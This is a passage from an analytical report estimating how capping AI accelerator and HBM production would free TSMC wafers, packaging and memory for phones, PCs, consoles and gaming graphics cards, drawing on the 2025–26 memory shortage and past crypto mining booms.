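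Even 150,000 wafers may be too high. Blackwell combines two large processor dies, and if Rubin uses two of about the same size as the H100's, around 30 GPUs would fit on a wafer. A million GPUs would need about 33,000 wafers, or 50,000 if a third of the GPUs were defective. The model's figure implies only six or seven good GPUs per wafer. It may include the server processors and switches that accompany each GPU, but those would probably not account for the whole difference. A safer range is 50,000 to 150,000 wafers per million Rubin GPUs, or 11 to 34 percent of the N3 wafers phone makers use in 2026.

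A cap that took effect in 2026 would also free 5 nm lines, because Chiam and colleagues expect Blackwell to outsell Rubin that year. These lines make many mid-range phone processors and graphics cards. With less demand for 3 nm chips, TSMC would have less reason to keep converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm.

### How much could phone and PC makers use?

Phone and PC makers could most easily use extra wafers for chips they already sell on N3, because TSMC already has the masks for those chips, the patterned plates used to print each layer.

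Device makers would get little from a cap in its first two quarters. Factories use masks specific to each chip design from the early steps of production, so they cannot turn a half-finished Rubin wafer into phone processors. They would have to start with blank wafers, then package and test the chips.

Differences between versions of N3 are a smaller obstacle. Rubin and Trainium3 use N3P, while TPU v7 uses N3E. N3P is a slightly shrunken N3E and shares most of its equipment and design rules, so TSMC should be able to switch capacity between them without rebuilding a line. A company still making an N3B chip would probably have to wait longer for extra supply, because N3B differs more.

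Weak demand would probably limit the benefit more than any technical problem would. Wei said in April that memory prices had softened the PC and phone markets, though expensive phones were still doing better. In October he again said price-sensitive markets were under pressure, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

As a rough guide, if every N3 buyer outside AI could sell 10 percent more chips than it can get, phone makers would need about 44,000 more wafers, and the makers of PC processors, ordinary server processors and other chips would need about 36,000. The total of 80,000 is more than the 50,000 wafers at the low end of the range but about half of the 150,000 at the high end. Preventing either two or three million Rubin GPUs would leave a surplus.

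Much of that surplus would most likely go to server processors. In July TSMC said it worked with customers to allocate wafers to balance the numbers of CPUs, GPUs and other AI chips, which all use the same leading-edge processes. Demand is strong for server CPUs but not for phones. Even if a cap reduced orders for the CPUs in AI servers, cloud companies could still buy CPUs for ordinary computing. So cloud data centre owners might benefit from freed N3 capacity sooner than phone buyers.

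Mid-range phones are another possible market, because many still use 4 nm, 5 nm or older processes. Their makers would need a lower price and a year or more to redesign the chips for N3. TSMC may be able to cut its price from about 2027, when it will have finished writing off some of its original N3 equipment. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said margins on older nodes are generally very high after that point, so TSMC would have room for discounts if the lines would otherwise stand idle.

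Some customers may have left TSMC by then. Chiam and colleagues expect the shortage to push companies towards Samsung and Intel, and note that Tesla already splits two chip programmes between Samsung and TSMC. A company that had paid to redesign a chip for another factory would have little reason to return for a few spare wafers.

### Phone makers are moving to 2 nm

The best evidence that AI has changed what phone companies do is their move to TSMC's 2 nm family, N2. *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026) reports that phone chip designers are moving their flagship processors to 2 nm in 2026, partly for better specifications but mainly to avoid the heavily booked 3 nm lines and secure more supply.

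The move has not ended the competition. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that 2 nm capacity was also short late in the third quarter. AMD uses 2 nm for part of the MI400, and Chiam and colleagues expect AI demand to move from 3 nm to 2 nm. *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* (Liu, 2026) suggests that phone chip designers may have to divide their products between nodes through 2027, with only selected flagships on 2 nm.

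N2 supply is growing quickly. The process provided none of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter and 8 percent in the third, and Observer reports that Wei expects annual capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027. But much of that growth is for data centres, so phone makers can't count on getting all of it.

The timing of a cap would therefore affect who gained from it. In 2026 it would free mainly N3 and 5 nm wafers, which suit the phones and PCs already on sale. By 2028 the newest phone processors will probably be on N2 or A14, and spare N3 wafers would mostly help cheaper models. Makers of flagship phones would benefit more if the cap kept accelerators from filling the N2 lines, and they wouldn't have to redesign their chips, which would already be made there.

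### Why packaging shortages affect consumers less

TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines are separate from its wafer lines and have been at least as short of capacity. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing and that 3 nm wafers had become the main limit. By July, packaging was limiting TSMC's customers again, and Chen lists CoWoS, 3 nm and 2 nm as all in short supply in September.

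Few consumer chips depend on those lines, but some PC chips use other kinds of advanced packaging. Intel joins the parts of its recent laptop and desktop processors with its own Foveros technology. AMD's X3D desktop processors, popular with gamers, have extra memory that TSMC stacks on the processor using its SoIC method. AMD also uses SoIC for its accelerators, so these desktop chips are among the few consumer products that compete directly with AI for advanced packaging.

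Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* (2026) says that higher CoWoS prices would have a limited direct effect on mainstream phones and laptops, because most don't use the technology. It also quotes Faisal Kawoosa of the research firm Techarc as saying that flagship phones use CoWoS much as AI chips do and that their costs will rise directly. His claim is hard to reconcile with Apple's use of a different method, InFO, and the article names no phone that uses CoWoS.

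A packaging shortage could help phone makers. If TSMC can package only so many accelerators, it has little reason to make wafers for more, and it can sell that wafer capacity to other customers. More packaging lines would remove that limit and increase AI firms' demand for wafers. Business Standard cites industry estimates that CoWoS capacity is above 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026), relaying Taiwan's *China Times*, gives more than 130,000 and 200,000. On either estimate, packaging capacity would grow by at least half in a year. Chipmakers wait up to eight months for some packaging machines, whereas Wei says a new wafer plant takes two to three years to build.

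This makes a cap on packaging more precise than a cap on wafers, but also easier to avoid. Nvidia has used Amkor, an American company, to package accelerators bound for China. Google and Amazon are adopting EMIB, an Intel packaging method, for some of their chips. A limit on TSMC's CoWoS lines alone would send more work to Amkor and Intel, so regulators would have to cover them too. If the limit also covered Foveros and SoIC, it would begin to affect PCs.

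Wei said in July that some customers' chips now need more test equipment and that testers had become scarce. Every processor needs testing before sale, so a shortage of testers could delay even phone and PC chips that don't use CoWoS packaging.

### What the competition has cost device makers so far

TSMC has not published its wafer prices, and reports of increases differ. TechNode's sources expect 3 nm wafer prices to rise by up to 15 percent in the second half of 2026. For 2027, Business Standard reports increases of 5 to 10 percent on advanced wafers, extra charges for customers that want more than their allocation, and some costs rising by as much as 25 percent. Taiwanese media expect only 3 to 6 percent, according to 최 in *TSMC 3분기 매출 51% 급증…AI 붐 지속에 시장 전망치 상회*. CoWoS prices may rise by 10 to 20 percent, according to Asianet Newsable.

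TSMC has not confirmed any of these figures. When an analyst asked in October whether price increases would apply to existing orders or only to extra capacity, Wei didn't answer directly, Observer reports. He said prices depend on the technology, the customer's market and where TSMC makes the chip.

Even a 25 percent rise in wafer prices would add only about $7.50 to the roughly $30 of silicon in a phone processor, and about $15 for a laptop processor twice the size. Asianet Newsable attributes Apple's price increases so far on iPhones and MacBooks to memory, not wafers.

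The evidence that device makers have delayed products is weaker. These reports include no example of a phone or PC processor that came out late because TSMC was short of wafers. Smaller delays may have gone unreported, since companies rarely explain why a chip comes out in March instead of January.

The shortage probably affects some companies much more than others. Chen's supply-chain sources say that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging capacity, and that Amazon's chip unit has recently gained more 3 nm capacity. Apple can therefore protect its phones and computers fairly well. Qualcomm, MediaTek and the phone brands that buy from them have less bargaining power, so an accelerator cap would help them more than it would help Apple.

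## What did the memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 do to phones, PCs and consoles?

The memory shortage made phones and PCs much more expensive and drove many of the cheapest models off the market. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of both fell by more than a fifth from a year earlier. The shortage is the best available evidence of what happens to consumer goods when AI firms want more of a shared input than factories can make. It also helps show how much memory a cap on AI chips might free up for other buyers, and whether phone and PC makers would get it.

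### Why one bit of HBM costs three bits of ordinary DRAM

Tiny vertical wires connect the eight, twelve or more DRAM chips in an HBM stack (*DRAM Deficit*, University of Southern California, 2026). Ordinary DRAM chips sit side by side on a circuit board and don't need these wires.

Makers get fewer bits from a wafer of HBM than from a wafer of conventional DRAM. The vertical wires and the wide connection to the processor take up area that could hold memory cells. Stacking also wastes chips, because one bad layer or joint can spoil the whole stack. If each layer has a 98 percent chance of working, 85 percent of eight-layer stacks will work but only 78 percent of twelve-layer stacks. If HBM needs twice the area per bit and a third of the output is lost in production, a wafer yields a third as many bits as it would of conventional DRAM. These numbers are illustrative, but Micron reports the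 same ratio. Its chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, says in *AI's Brutal Trade-off* (Chan 2026) that the company gives up three bits of conventional DRAM for each extra bit of HBM.

Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to rise to nearly four with HBM4, the generation that Nvidia's Rubin uses, and to increase further with HBM4E in 2027. Nvidia also wants faster data transfer than memory makers can easily deliver, so the makers have to reject more of their output.

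In their March 2026 model, the same researchers calculate that 27.7 billion gigabits would be nearly 80 percent of HBM demand in 2026 and about 7 percent of all DRAM demand. (A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory uses 64 gigabits.) This implies that HBM demand is about 35 billion gigabits out of a total of about 396 billion, or 9 percent of the bits. Because HBM needs three times as much wafer capacity per bit as other DRAM, it takes about 22 percent of the capacity.

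### How the shortage developed

DRAM prices rose sharply in late 2025. Memory makers had moved production towards HBM and high-capacity server memory, according to *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) by the market research firm IDC. IDC expected the supply of DRAM to grow by only 16 percent in 2026, and the supply of NAND, the flash memory that stores files, by only 17 percent, which is slow for this industry.

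HBM took much of that growth. The research firm TrendForce expected HBM demand to rise about 70 percent in 2026, according to USC. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, demand would rise from about 21 billion to 35 billion gigabits, and the increase would use capacity that could make about 43 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM.

But HBM was only part of the problem. If total DRAM output grew by 16 percent to 396 billion gigabits, it rose by about 55 billion, and HBM accounted for 14 billion of that. Output of ordinary DRAM would then have grown by about 40 billion gigabits, or 13 percent, in the same year that phone and PC makers ran short. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from three firms and assumes that demand equalled supply, but it suggests that servers also took ordinary memory that would have gone into consumer devices.

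Memory prices rose within months. TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM, the prices that large customers negotiate, to rise 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Invezz's *How are PC, smartphone makers handling memory chip shortage?*. In the second quarter, average prices rose a further 47 percent for DRAM and 63 percent for NAND, according to Mediasat's *IDC прогнозирует рост средней цены смартфона в 2027 году до 682 долларов* (2026), a Ukrainian outlet's account of IDC's December forecast. The third-quarter increase was in the low double digits. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that memory costs rose about 350 percent in a year, to about four and a half times their earlier level.

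### Forecasts and measured shipments

In December 2025 IDC published a moderate and a pessimistic scenario for 2026. By February it described the outlook as worse than its pessimistic scenario (IDC, *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes*, 2026). It lowered its phone forecast again in May (IDC, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026*, 2026) and in August, when it predicted the steepest annual fall on record (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026). The December 2026 figures come from Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026).

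| Date of IDC forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average phone price in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (scenarios) | −2.9% or −5.2% | +3% to +8% | – |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +14% | +1.9% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | about +21% | −1.1% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | +27.6% | about −3% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | +28.7% | −12.6% |

The May price rise is calculated from IDC's forecast of $550 and an average of about $455 in 2025. The August figure for 2027 is also a calculation, which adds back the 72 million phones that IDC removed from its forecast in December.

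IDC's PC forecasts worsened in the same way. In November 2025 the firm expected shipments to fall 2.4 percent in 2026. It raised that to 11.3 percent in February and 13.9 percent in December. It had also expected a flat market in 2027 but now predicts another fall of 11.2 percent, to 227 million units. Ubrani and Reith (2026), also at IDC, forecast in March that tablet shipments would fall 7.6 percent.

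Actual shipments fell later than the forecasts did, but then fell quickly. PC shipments fell only 3.8 percent in the second quarter, but 20.1 percent in the third, to 62.7 million, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Sellers had bought early to avoid price rises, which moved some sales into the first half of the year. The research firm Omdia put the third-quarter fall at 21 percent, according to TechRadar's *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*. Phone shipments fell 22 percent in the third quarter, from 327.3 million to 255.3 million.

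These are preliminary counts of devices sent to sellers, so they can rise while customers buy less. IDC noted in October that some phone makers had increased production because they expected components to be scarcer in 2027. That may be why, between August and December, IDC raised its forecast for 2026 and sharply cut its forecast for 2027. Sales to customers were still weak in the fourth quarter. Mediasat reports that phone sales fell 22 percent in China during the Singles' Day sale and 30 percent in India over the same period.

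Counterpoint, another research firm, expects phone shipments to fall by 6 percent in 2027, about half the drop IDC forecasts, according to Prokerala's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). The two firms' forecasts for 2026 are almost identical.

AI was only one cause of the decline. IDC also blamed the war between the United States and Iran, a weakening economy and rising prices for other components. But only the memory shortage would explain both the size of the price rises and which companies lost sales.

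### Higher prices and less memory

Phone makers first made fairly small price increases on their expensive models. Samsung launched the basic Galaxy S26 at $899, up 4.7 percent from its predecessor, and the S26 Plus at $1,099, up 10 percent. Samsung later raised prices across the S26 line, and Apple added $100 to the price of the iPhone 18 Pro, according to Tom's Guide's *Global smartphone shipments plunge a record 22%*.

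PC makers were more exposed, because memory makes up more of a computer's cost. HP's finance chief said early in 2026 that memory accounted for 35 percent of the cost of a PC's materials, up from 15–18 percent. Dell raised the price of business computers with 32 gigabytes of memory by $130 to $230. IDC estimated that by the fourth quarter the average PC cost 34.8 percent more than a year earlier.

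Device makers also sold less memory for the same price. In February IDC gave the example of a phone that might once have had 12 gigabytes of working memory and 256 gigabytes of storage, but might now have 8 and 128 at the same price. It expected flagship phones to stay at 12 gigabytes of working memory instead of moving to 16. Price figures therefore leave out part of the effect on consumers, especially those who want to run AI models on their own computers, which takes a lot of memory.

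The figures overstate the price increase in one respect, because average prices rise when cheap phones disappear, even if no remaining model gets more expensive. IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, about 50 percent more than in 2025, but expects individual brands to raise prices by 10 to 30 percent.

The same problem affects any estimate of how strongly buyers respond to prices. A 14 percent fall in shipments and a 28.7 percent rise in the average price imply a price elasticity of about 0.6. The true figure is probably higher, because the price of a typical model rose by less than the average price did. But if it were 0.6, a 30 percent cut in the supply of phones would raise prices by about 80 percent, compared with 43 percent at an elasticity of 1.

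### Why cheap phones suffered most

A gigabyte of memory costs about the same in a cheap phone as in an expensive one, so a price rise increases the cost of making a cheap phone by a much larger percentage. In late 2025 IDC put memory at 15 to 20 percent of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone and 10 to 15 percent in a flagship.

Suppose a $150 phone has $110 of parts, including $22 of memory. If the price of memory rises 350 percent, the memory costs $99, which adds $77 to the cost of making the phone, or about half its retail price. The same increase would add $189 to the cost of a $1,000 phone with $54 of memory, or 19 percent of its price. The maker of the $1,000 phone also has a bigger profit margin to absorb some of the increase.

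Large companies could also get memory on better terms. IDC noted in 2025 that Apple and Samsung could secure supplies 12 to 24 months in advance, and Samsung makes its own memory. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung's phone shipments fell 5.8 percent and Apple's fell 4 percent, according to IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026). Shipments from Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo, which sell many cheaper phones, fell 29 to 35 percent. Apple and Samsung together accounted for only about 6 million of the 72 million fall in phone shipments.

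Shipments of phones under $100 fell fastest. Makers shipped 173 million of them in 2025, but Popal and colleagues report that shipments fell by almost 60 percent in the second quarter of 2026. IDC expects about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. That loss of 353 million exceeds the expected fall of about 314 million in the whole market, so the number of phones above $200 would rise slightly, though some of those would be models that used to cost less.

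The effects are worst in poorer countries. IDC reported in February that phones under $150 made up nearly 60 percent of sales in Africa and 30 percent in India. It forecast that phone shipments in 2026 would fall 20.6 percent in the Middle East and Africa, according to BizTechReports (2026), and 10.5 percent in China. IDC expected some buyers to keep their old phones, buy used ones or go back to basic phones without apps. People in richer countries can more often spread the cost of an expensive phone over several years.

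### Consoles

The evidence on games consoles is thinner and comes mostly from early 2026 press reports. Sony was considering delaying the next PlayStation to 2028 or 2029, according to USC, and Nintendo planned to raise the prices of its existing consoles. Invezz described reports of possible delays to the PlayStation 6 and a new Meta headset. These plans and rumours do not show how many console sales the shortage prevented.

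Console makers have fewer ways to adapt than phone makers. Developers write games for a fixed amount of memory, so a company can't halve the memory in a console it already sells. It has to absorb the higher cost of parts, raise the console's price or, for a new console, delay the launch.

### What halving HBM production would free

Halving HBM production would remove 17.5 billion gigabits. The same wafers could make three times as much ordinary DRAM, about 52 billion gigabits, or 13 percent of all DRAM demand in 2026. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that consumer devices use about 111 billion gigabits.

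This calculation assumes that makers convert every freed wafer to ordinary DRAM, that conversion takes no time and that the ratio stays at three to one. If the ratio were four to one, halving HBM would free 70 billion gigabits, or 18 percent of demand. If the ratio stayed at three to one but makers converted only half of the freed wafers, halving HBM would free 26 billion gigabits, or 7 percent of demand.

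The consumer shortfall is smaller than any of these figures. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent cut in consumer shipments frees 11 billion gigabits, so the 14 percent fall in phones and PCs corresponds to about 15.5 billion. If halving HBM freed 52 billion gigabits and buyers of ordinary DRAM shared it in proportion to their current use, consumer devices would get about 16 billion. That would be just enough to replace the lost phones and PCs, but it would not return prices to their 2025 level.

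An HBM cap could also free ordinary DRAM that AI servers use. Nvidia's Vera server processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as its predecessor, and serves two Rubin GPUs. That is 768 gigabytes per GPU, alongside 288 gigabytes of HBM, which takes as much wafer capacity as 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The ordinary memory therefore takes almost as much wafer capacity as the HBM. Vera uses LPDDR5X, the same type of memory as many phones, so phone makers could use some of that production.

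### Would consumers get the freed memory?

Server owners would compete for memory. Chiam and colleagues expect growing demand for server memory to more than offset weaker sales of phones, PCs and other consumer electronics for two years. Companies are replacing ageing servers, and a cap on accelerators might lead AI firms to buy more ordinary servers.

Many of those buyers already have contracts. IDC estimates that supply agreements and committed AI orders cover about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity (Gangwar). Some of the agreements run until 2030 or 2031 (IT之家, *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑*, 2026). IDC therefore expects consumers to benefit slowly even if AI demand cools (Hunt, *Think PC prices are bad now?*, 2026). A legal limit on HBM would override HBM orders, but AI firms could still hold contracts for ordinary server memory.

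Chiam and colleagues report that profit margins on ordinary DRAM had caught up with, or passed, those on HBM under existing contracts. A maker that lost HBM orders could therefore switch to ordinary memory without losing much profit, at least at first. Makers also no longer earn more from HBM, which weakens the case that it is still drawing capacity away from consumers. That could change in 2027 if AI firms offer higher HBM prices to get more supply. An HBM cap might then help consumers mainly by preventing another shift away from ordinary DRAM.

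Adding 52 billion gigabits would increase the supply of ordinary DRAM by about 14.5 percent. How far memory prices fell would depend on how strongly buyers respond to price. If the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, prices would fall about 24 percent. At 0.3 they would fall 36 percent, leaving memory at almost three times its 2025 price. At 0.1 they would fall by about three quarters, nearly to their 2025 level. Demand probably responds weakly in the short run, because device makers can't do without memory, but nobody has a reliable figure for a shortage this large.

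Even a large fall in memory prices would take time to reach shops, because device makers would first have to use up memory they had already bought at high prices. Converting HBM production to ordinary DRAM should be easier than moving a phone processor to a new factory, since HBM and DRAM share much of their equipment. Memory is only part of the problem for PC makers, because AI data centres also buy large amounts of NAND storage. NAND comes from different production lines, so a limit on HBM would not directly provide more storage for laptops.

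The previous downturn may make memory companies cautious. Demand for PCs and phones fell after the pandemic, leaving memory companies with chips they could not sell. Prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year, and SK Hynix cut its investment by more than half. Memory companies therefore had few new cleanrooms ready when AI demand rose sharply. Chan expects little additional supply from new factories before late 2027, and IDC expects no relief for consumers until the second half of 2028.

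An HBM cap could start the same cycle again. If memory prices fell quickly, the three main makers might cancel new factories, and supply could be tight again when demand next rose.

### A cap on all DRAM wafers

A cap on total DRAM wafers would probably hurt consumers more than the 2026 shortage did. That shortage happened while DRAM output was growing, but a tight wafer cap would cut output or stop its growth.

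According to Chiam and colleagues' figures, the industry could make about 466 billion gigabits of memory if it used all its wafers for ordinary DRAM. A 10 percent cut would remove 47 billion. If all buyers shared the cut equally, consumer devices would lose 10 percent of their memory. If AI firms and server owners kept everything they now buy, consumer devices would lose about 42 percent. An equal split is unlikely, because when buyers competed on price in 2026, cheap phones lost memory supplies first.

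Existing contracts would make the imbalance worse. If half of capacity is already committed, a 10 percent cut in the total becomes a 20 percent cut for buyers of the other half. Phone companies with contracts would be safer than those without, so Apple and Samsung would again do better than smaller brands. Carmakers and university laboratories that buy ordinary DRAM would also have to compete for what was left.

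Even a cap that froze wafer numbers at their present level would block the new factories that IDC expects to ease the shortage in 2028. It could also stop Chinese makers from expanding. One of them, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), already supplies Xiaomi and Transsion, which sells many cheap phones in Africa. IDC thought in February that smaller Chinese suppliers might bring some relief, but not enough to offset the shortage. A cap on HBM alone would still let the new factories make memory for phones and PCs.

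## What would happen to gaming and workstation graphics cards?

The effect of a cap on AI chips is harder to predict for graphics cards than for any other consumer product. A cap would free wafers and memory for making them, but gaming cards can also run AI models, so AI firms that couldn't get enough accelerators might buy gaming cards instead. Cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of gaming cards in 2017 and 2021, when some sold for about twice their list price.

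Phone makers and AI firms place separate orders with TSMC, but Nvidia designs both accelerators and gaming chips, so it decides how to divide its wafers between them. Nvidia's chips were in about 90 percent of the desktop graphics cards shipped in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026).

### What a gaming card shares with an accelerator

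Nvidia's RTX 5090, its top gaming card, has almost as much silicon as the H100 and is made with the same family of TSMC processes. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card for engineers, film studios and AI developers, uses the same chip but has three times the memory. Prices in the table are list prices or rough figures from 2025.

| | H100 | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 5 nm family | 5 nm family | 5 nm family |
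| Chip area (mm²) | 814 | 750 | 750 |
| Memory | 80 GB of HBM | 32 GB of GDDR7 | 96 GB of GDDR7 |
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989 | about 420 | about 500 |
| Direct link between cards | yes | no | no |
| Price | about $25,000 | $1,999 | about $8,500 |

GDDR7 is a fast type of DRAM for graphics. Card makers solder it onto the board around the processor, so gaming cards don't need CoWoS packaging. GDDR7 transfers data more slowly than HBM. Thubron (2025), in *Nvidia and AMD could kill some low- to mid-range graphics cards*, notes that it shares factory capacity with other DRAM.

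Gaming cards lack the H100's fast links between chips, which matters most for training. Firms train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, and gaming cards have to send theirs through the computer's ordinary expansion slot, at about a seventh of the speed. Running a finished model that fits on one card requires almost no such communication.

The best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker for AI than data-centre chips and are arguably better value, according to Aarne and Petrie's 2025 study of verification hardware for AI chips, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They say large companies avoid gaming cards for legal and practical reasons. For example, Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card software forbids most use in data centres.

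Nvidia also earns far more from a wafer of accelerators than from a wafer of gaming chips. Before defects, a wafer holds about 70 chips the size of the RTX 5090's. The finished cards sell for about $140,000 at list price, and board makers and shops keep part of that. About 60 chips the size of the H100's, at $25,000 each, bring in $1.5 million. HBM and packaging add to the cost of an accelerator, but not nearly enough to offset the tenfold difference in revenue.

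Gaming brought in $3.7 billion in the quarter to January 2026, the last for which Nvidia reported it separately, according to Technews.lt's *„NVIDIA“ finansinėje ataskaitoje nebeliko žaidimų padalinio, vietoj to atsirado „Edge Computing“*. That was 5 percent of the company's total revenue of $68.1 billion (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia has since combined gaming with workstations, cars, robots and telecoms equipment in a category called Edge Computing. The table draws on Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia no longer reports sales of graphics solutions as a separate segment*, NVIDIA and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

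| Quarter ending | Data centre ($ billion) | Edge Computing ($ billion) | Edge Computing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 75.2 | 6.4 | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | 89.0 | 7.2 | 7.5% |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | 8.2 | 7.1% |

Gaming may not have grown in that time. Wccftech's *NVIDIA moves gaming segment under Edge Computing* attributes the category's growth in the April quarter to workstations and reports that weaker consumer demand partly offset their gains. Workstations and demand for computing in robots and other machines helped drive growth in the October quarter, according to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、8〜10月期は売上高倍増 フアン氏辞任後の初決算* (2026).

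### Supply and prices in 2026

Rumours of cuts to gaming card production began long before shipments fell. Sims (2025), in *Nvidia could slash GeForce RTX 50 production by up to 40%*, relayed a claim from Board Channels, a Chinese distributors' forum, that Nvidia might make 30 to 40 percent fewer RTX 50 cards in the first half of 2026. Kundu, in *Nvidia is reportedly cutting RTX 50-series production to focus on AI demand*, later reported a cut of 15 to 20 percent through at least the third quarter.

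Shipments of desktop cards rose instead, to 24.3 million in the first half of 2026, 17 percent more than a year earlier. The second quarter's 12.5 million was the highest quarterly total since early 2022. The cuts may have affected only China, or Nvidia may have cut back from a plan to make many more cards. Jon Peddie, whose firm counts the shipments, thinks buyers rushed to get cards before prices rose further.

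Graphics card shipments fell 9.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to 11.2 million. Over ten years, third-quarter shipments had risen by an average of 13.6 percent, according to Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*. An average rise would have brought shipments to about 14.1 million, nearly 3 million more. Shipments of data-centre GPU boards rose 29 percent in the same quarter, according to Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*. He attributes the fall in graphics card shipments partly to AI demand, which pushed up the cost of memory and other parts, but also to an earlier rush to buy and a lack of new products. He forecasts shipments of 33.6 million cards in 2028, a quarter fewer than in 2025.

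Nvidia may now be cutting supply further. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%*, reports that Nvidia told card makers to expect 20 to 30 percent fewer gaming chips from November 2026 to January 2027. The claim again comes from Board Channels, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it, but this time there is some supporting evidence. Leon (2026), in *PC Gamers Face Another Price Squeeze as NVIDIA Slashes Gaming GPU Supply*, reports that the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times* attributes the smaller gaming shipments to heavy demand for AI servers. Faisal also reports that AMD has cut card supplies to its Chinese partners by 20 to 50 percent since October.

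Prices rose most for the top card. The RTX 5090 was selling for more than $4,000 in May, twice its list price, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs*. Faisal found one American listing at $6,249.99 and put the cheapest in Japan at about $7,500. A single listing is weak evidence of what people pay, but the Japanese price suggests that the American one was not an outlier. In October, leakers claimed that Nvidia had stopped making the RTX 5090 and would use its chip only in professional and data-centre cards, but nobody has verified this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production*.

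Memory explains much of the pressure on the cheaper cards. According to Faisal, GDDR7 prices have risen by more than 150 percent. Murtaza (2026), in *Micron reportedly ends production of 2GB GDDR7 used in GeForce RTX*, reports that Micron stopped making the chips in current RTX 50 cards only months after increasing output. The 3-gigabyte chips cost two to three times as much as the 2-gigabyte ones. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*, attributes the delay of an improved RTX 50 range to that price.

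When memory is scarce, a seller does best with cards that earn the most per gigabyte. The RTX 5060 Ti had a list price of $379 with 8 gigabytes and $429 with 16, so the extra 8 gigabytes added only $50. Sims expected Nvidia to cut the 16-gigabyte version, among other cards, and Faisal reports that the 8-gigabyte version was the main one still reaching Chinese distributors in quantity.

Even a modest cap on HBM could relieve this shortage. If 45 million cards a year carry an average of 12 gigabytes each, they use about 4.3 billion gigabits, or 1 percent of all DRAM. Halving HBM output would free 52 billion gigabits of capacity, about twelve times what the cards need, though memory makers would have to choose to use it for GDDR7.

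### What happened when miners bought gaming cards

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by doing repetitive calculations, and gaming cards were well suited to mining Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Miners valued a card by how much it could earn. A card bought for $1,500 that earned $6 a day after electricity would pay for itself in 250 days, whatever its list price. Gamers had to compete with buyers who could still profit at double the price.

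In the first boom, Nvidia's GTX 1070, listed at $379, often sold for $700 or more in January 2018. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners bought more than three million cards in 2017, worth $776 million. That was well under a tenth of the year's shipments. In the second boom, the RTX 3080, listed at $699, resold for more than $1,500 during much of 2021. The firm estimated that miners bought about 700,000 cards in the first quarter of that year, or 6 percent of the total.

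Such small shares can't easily explain a doubling of prices. If miners took 6 percent of the supply, the formula used earlier for phones gives a price rise of about 6 percent at an elasticity of 1. Prices would double only at an elasticity of about 0.09, which is implausibly low. Miners bought a larger share of the models they concentrated on, and the estimates of their overall share may also be too low. In 2021, pandemic demand, factory shortages and resellers who bought up stock also raised prices, so the 2018 boom is better evidence of mining's effect.

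In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Nvidia with failing to tell investors that cryptocurrency mining was a significant element of its growth in gaming revenue, according to Technews.lt. Nvidia has now merged its gaming figures into a larger category, so outsiders would find a similar surge in purchases by AI buyers harder to spot.

Both booms ended abruptly. Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was 45 percent lower than a year before. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. Shipments of desktop cards fell from 13.4 million in the first quarter of that year to about 6.9 million in the third, partly because PC sales slumped after the pandemic. Miners also sold their used cards, which helped gamers but hurt companies selling new ones.

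### If AI firms turned to gaming cards

AI firms could move the market much more easily than miners did. Buying 6 percent of a year's 45 million cards, or 2.7 million, would cost about $11 billion at $4,000 each. That is 1.5 percent of the capital spending that five large technology companies plan for 2026.

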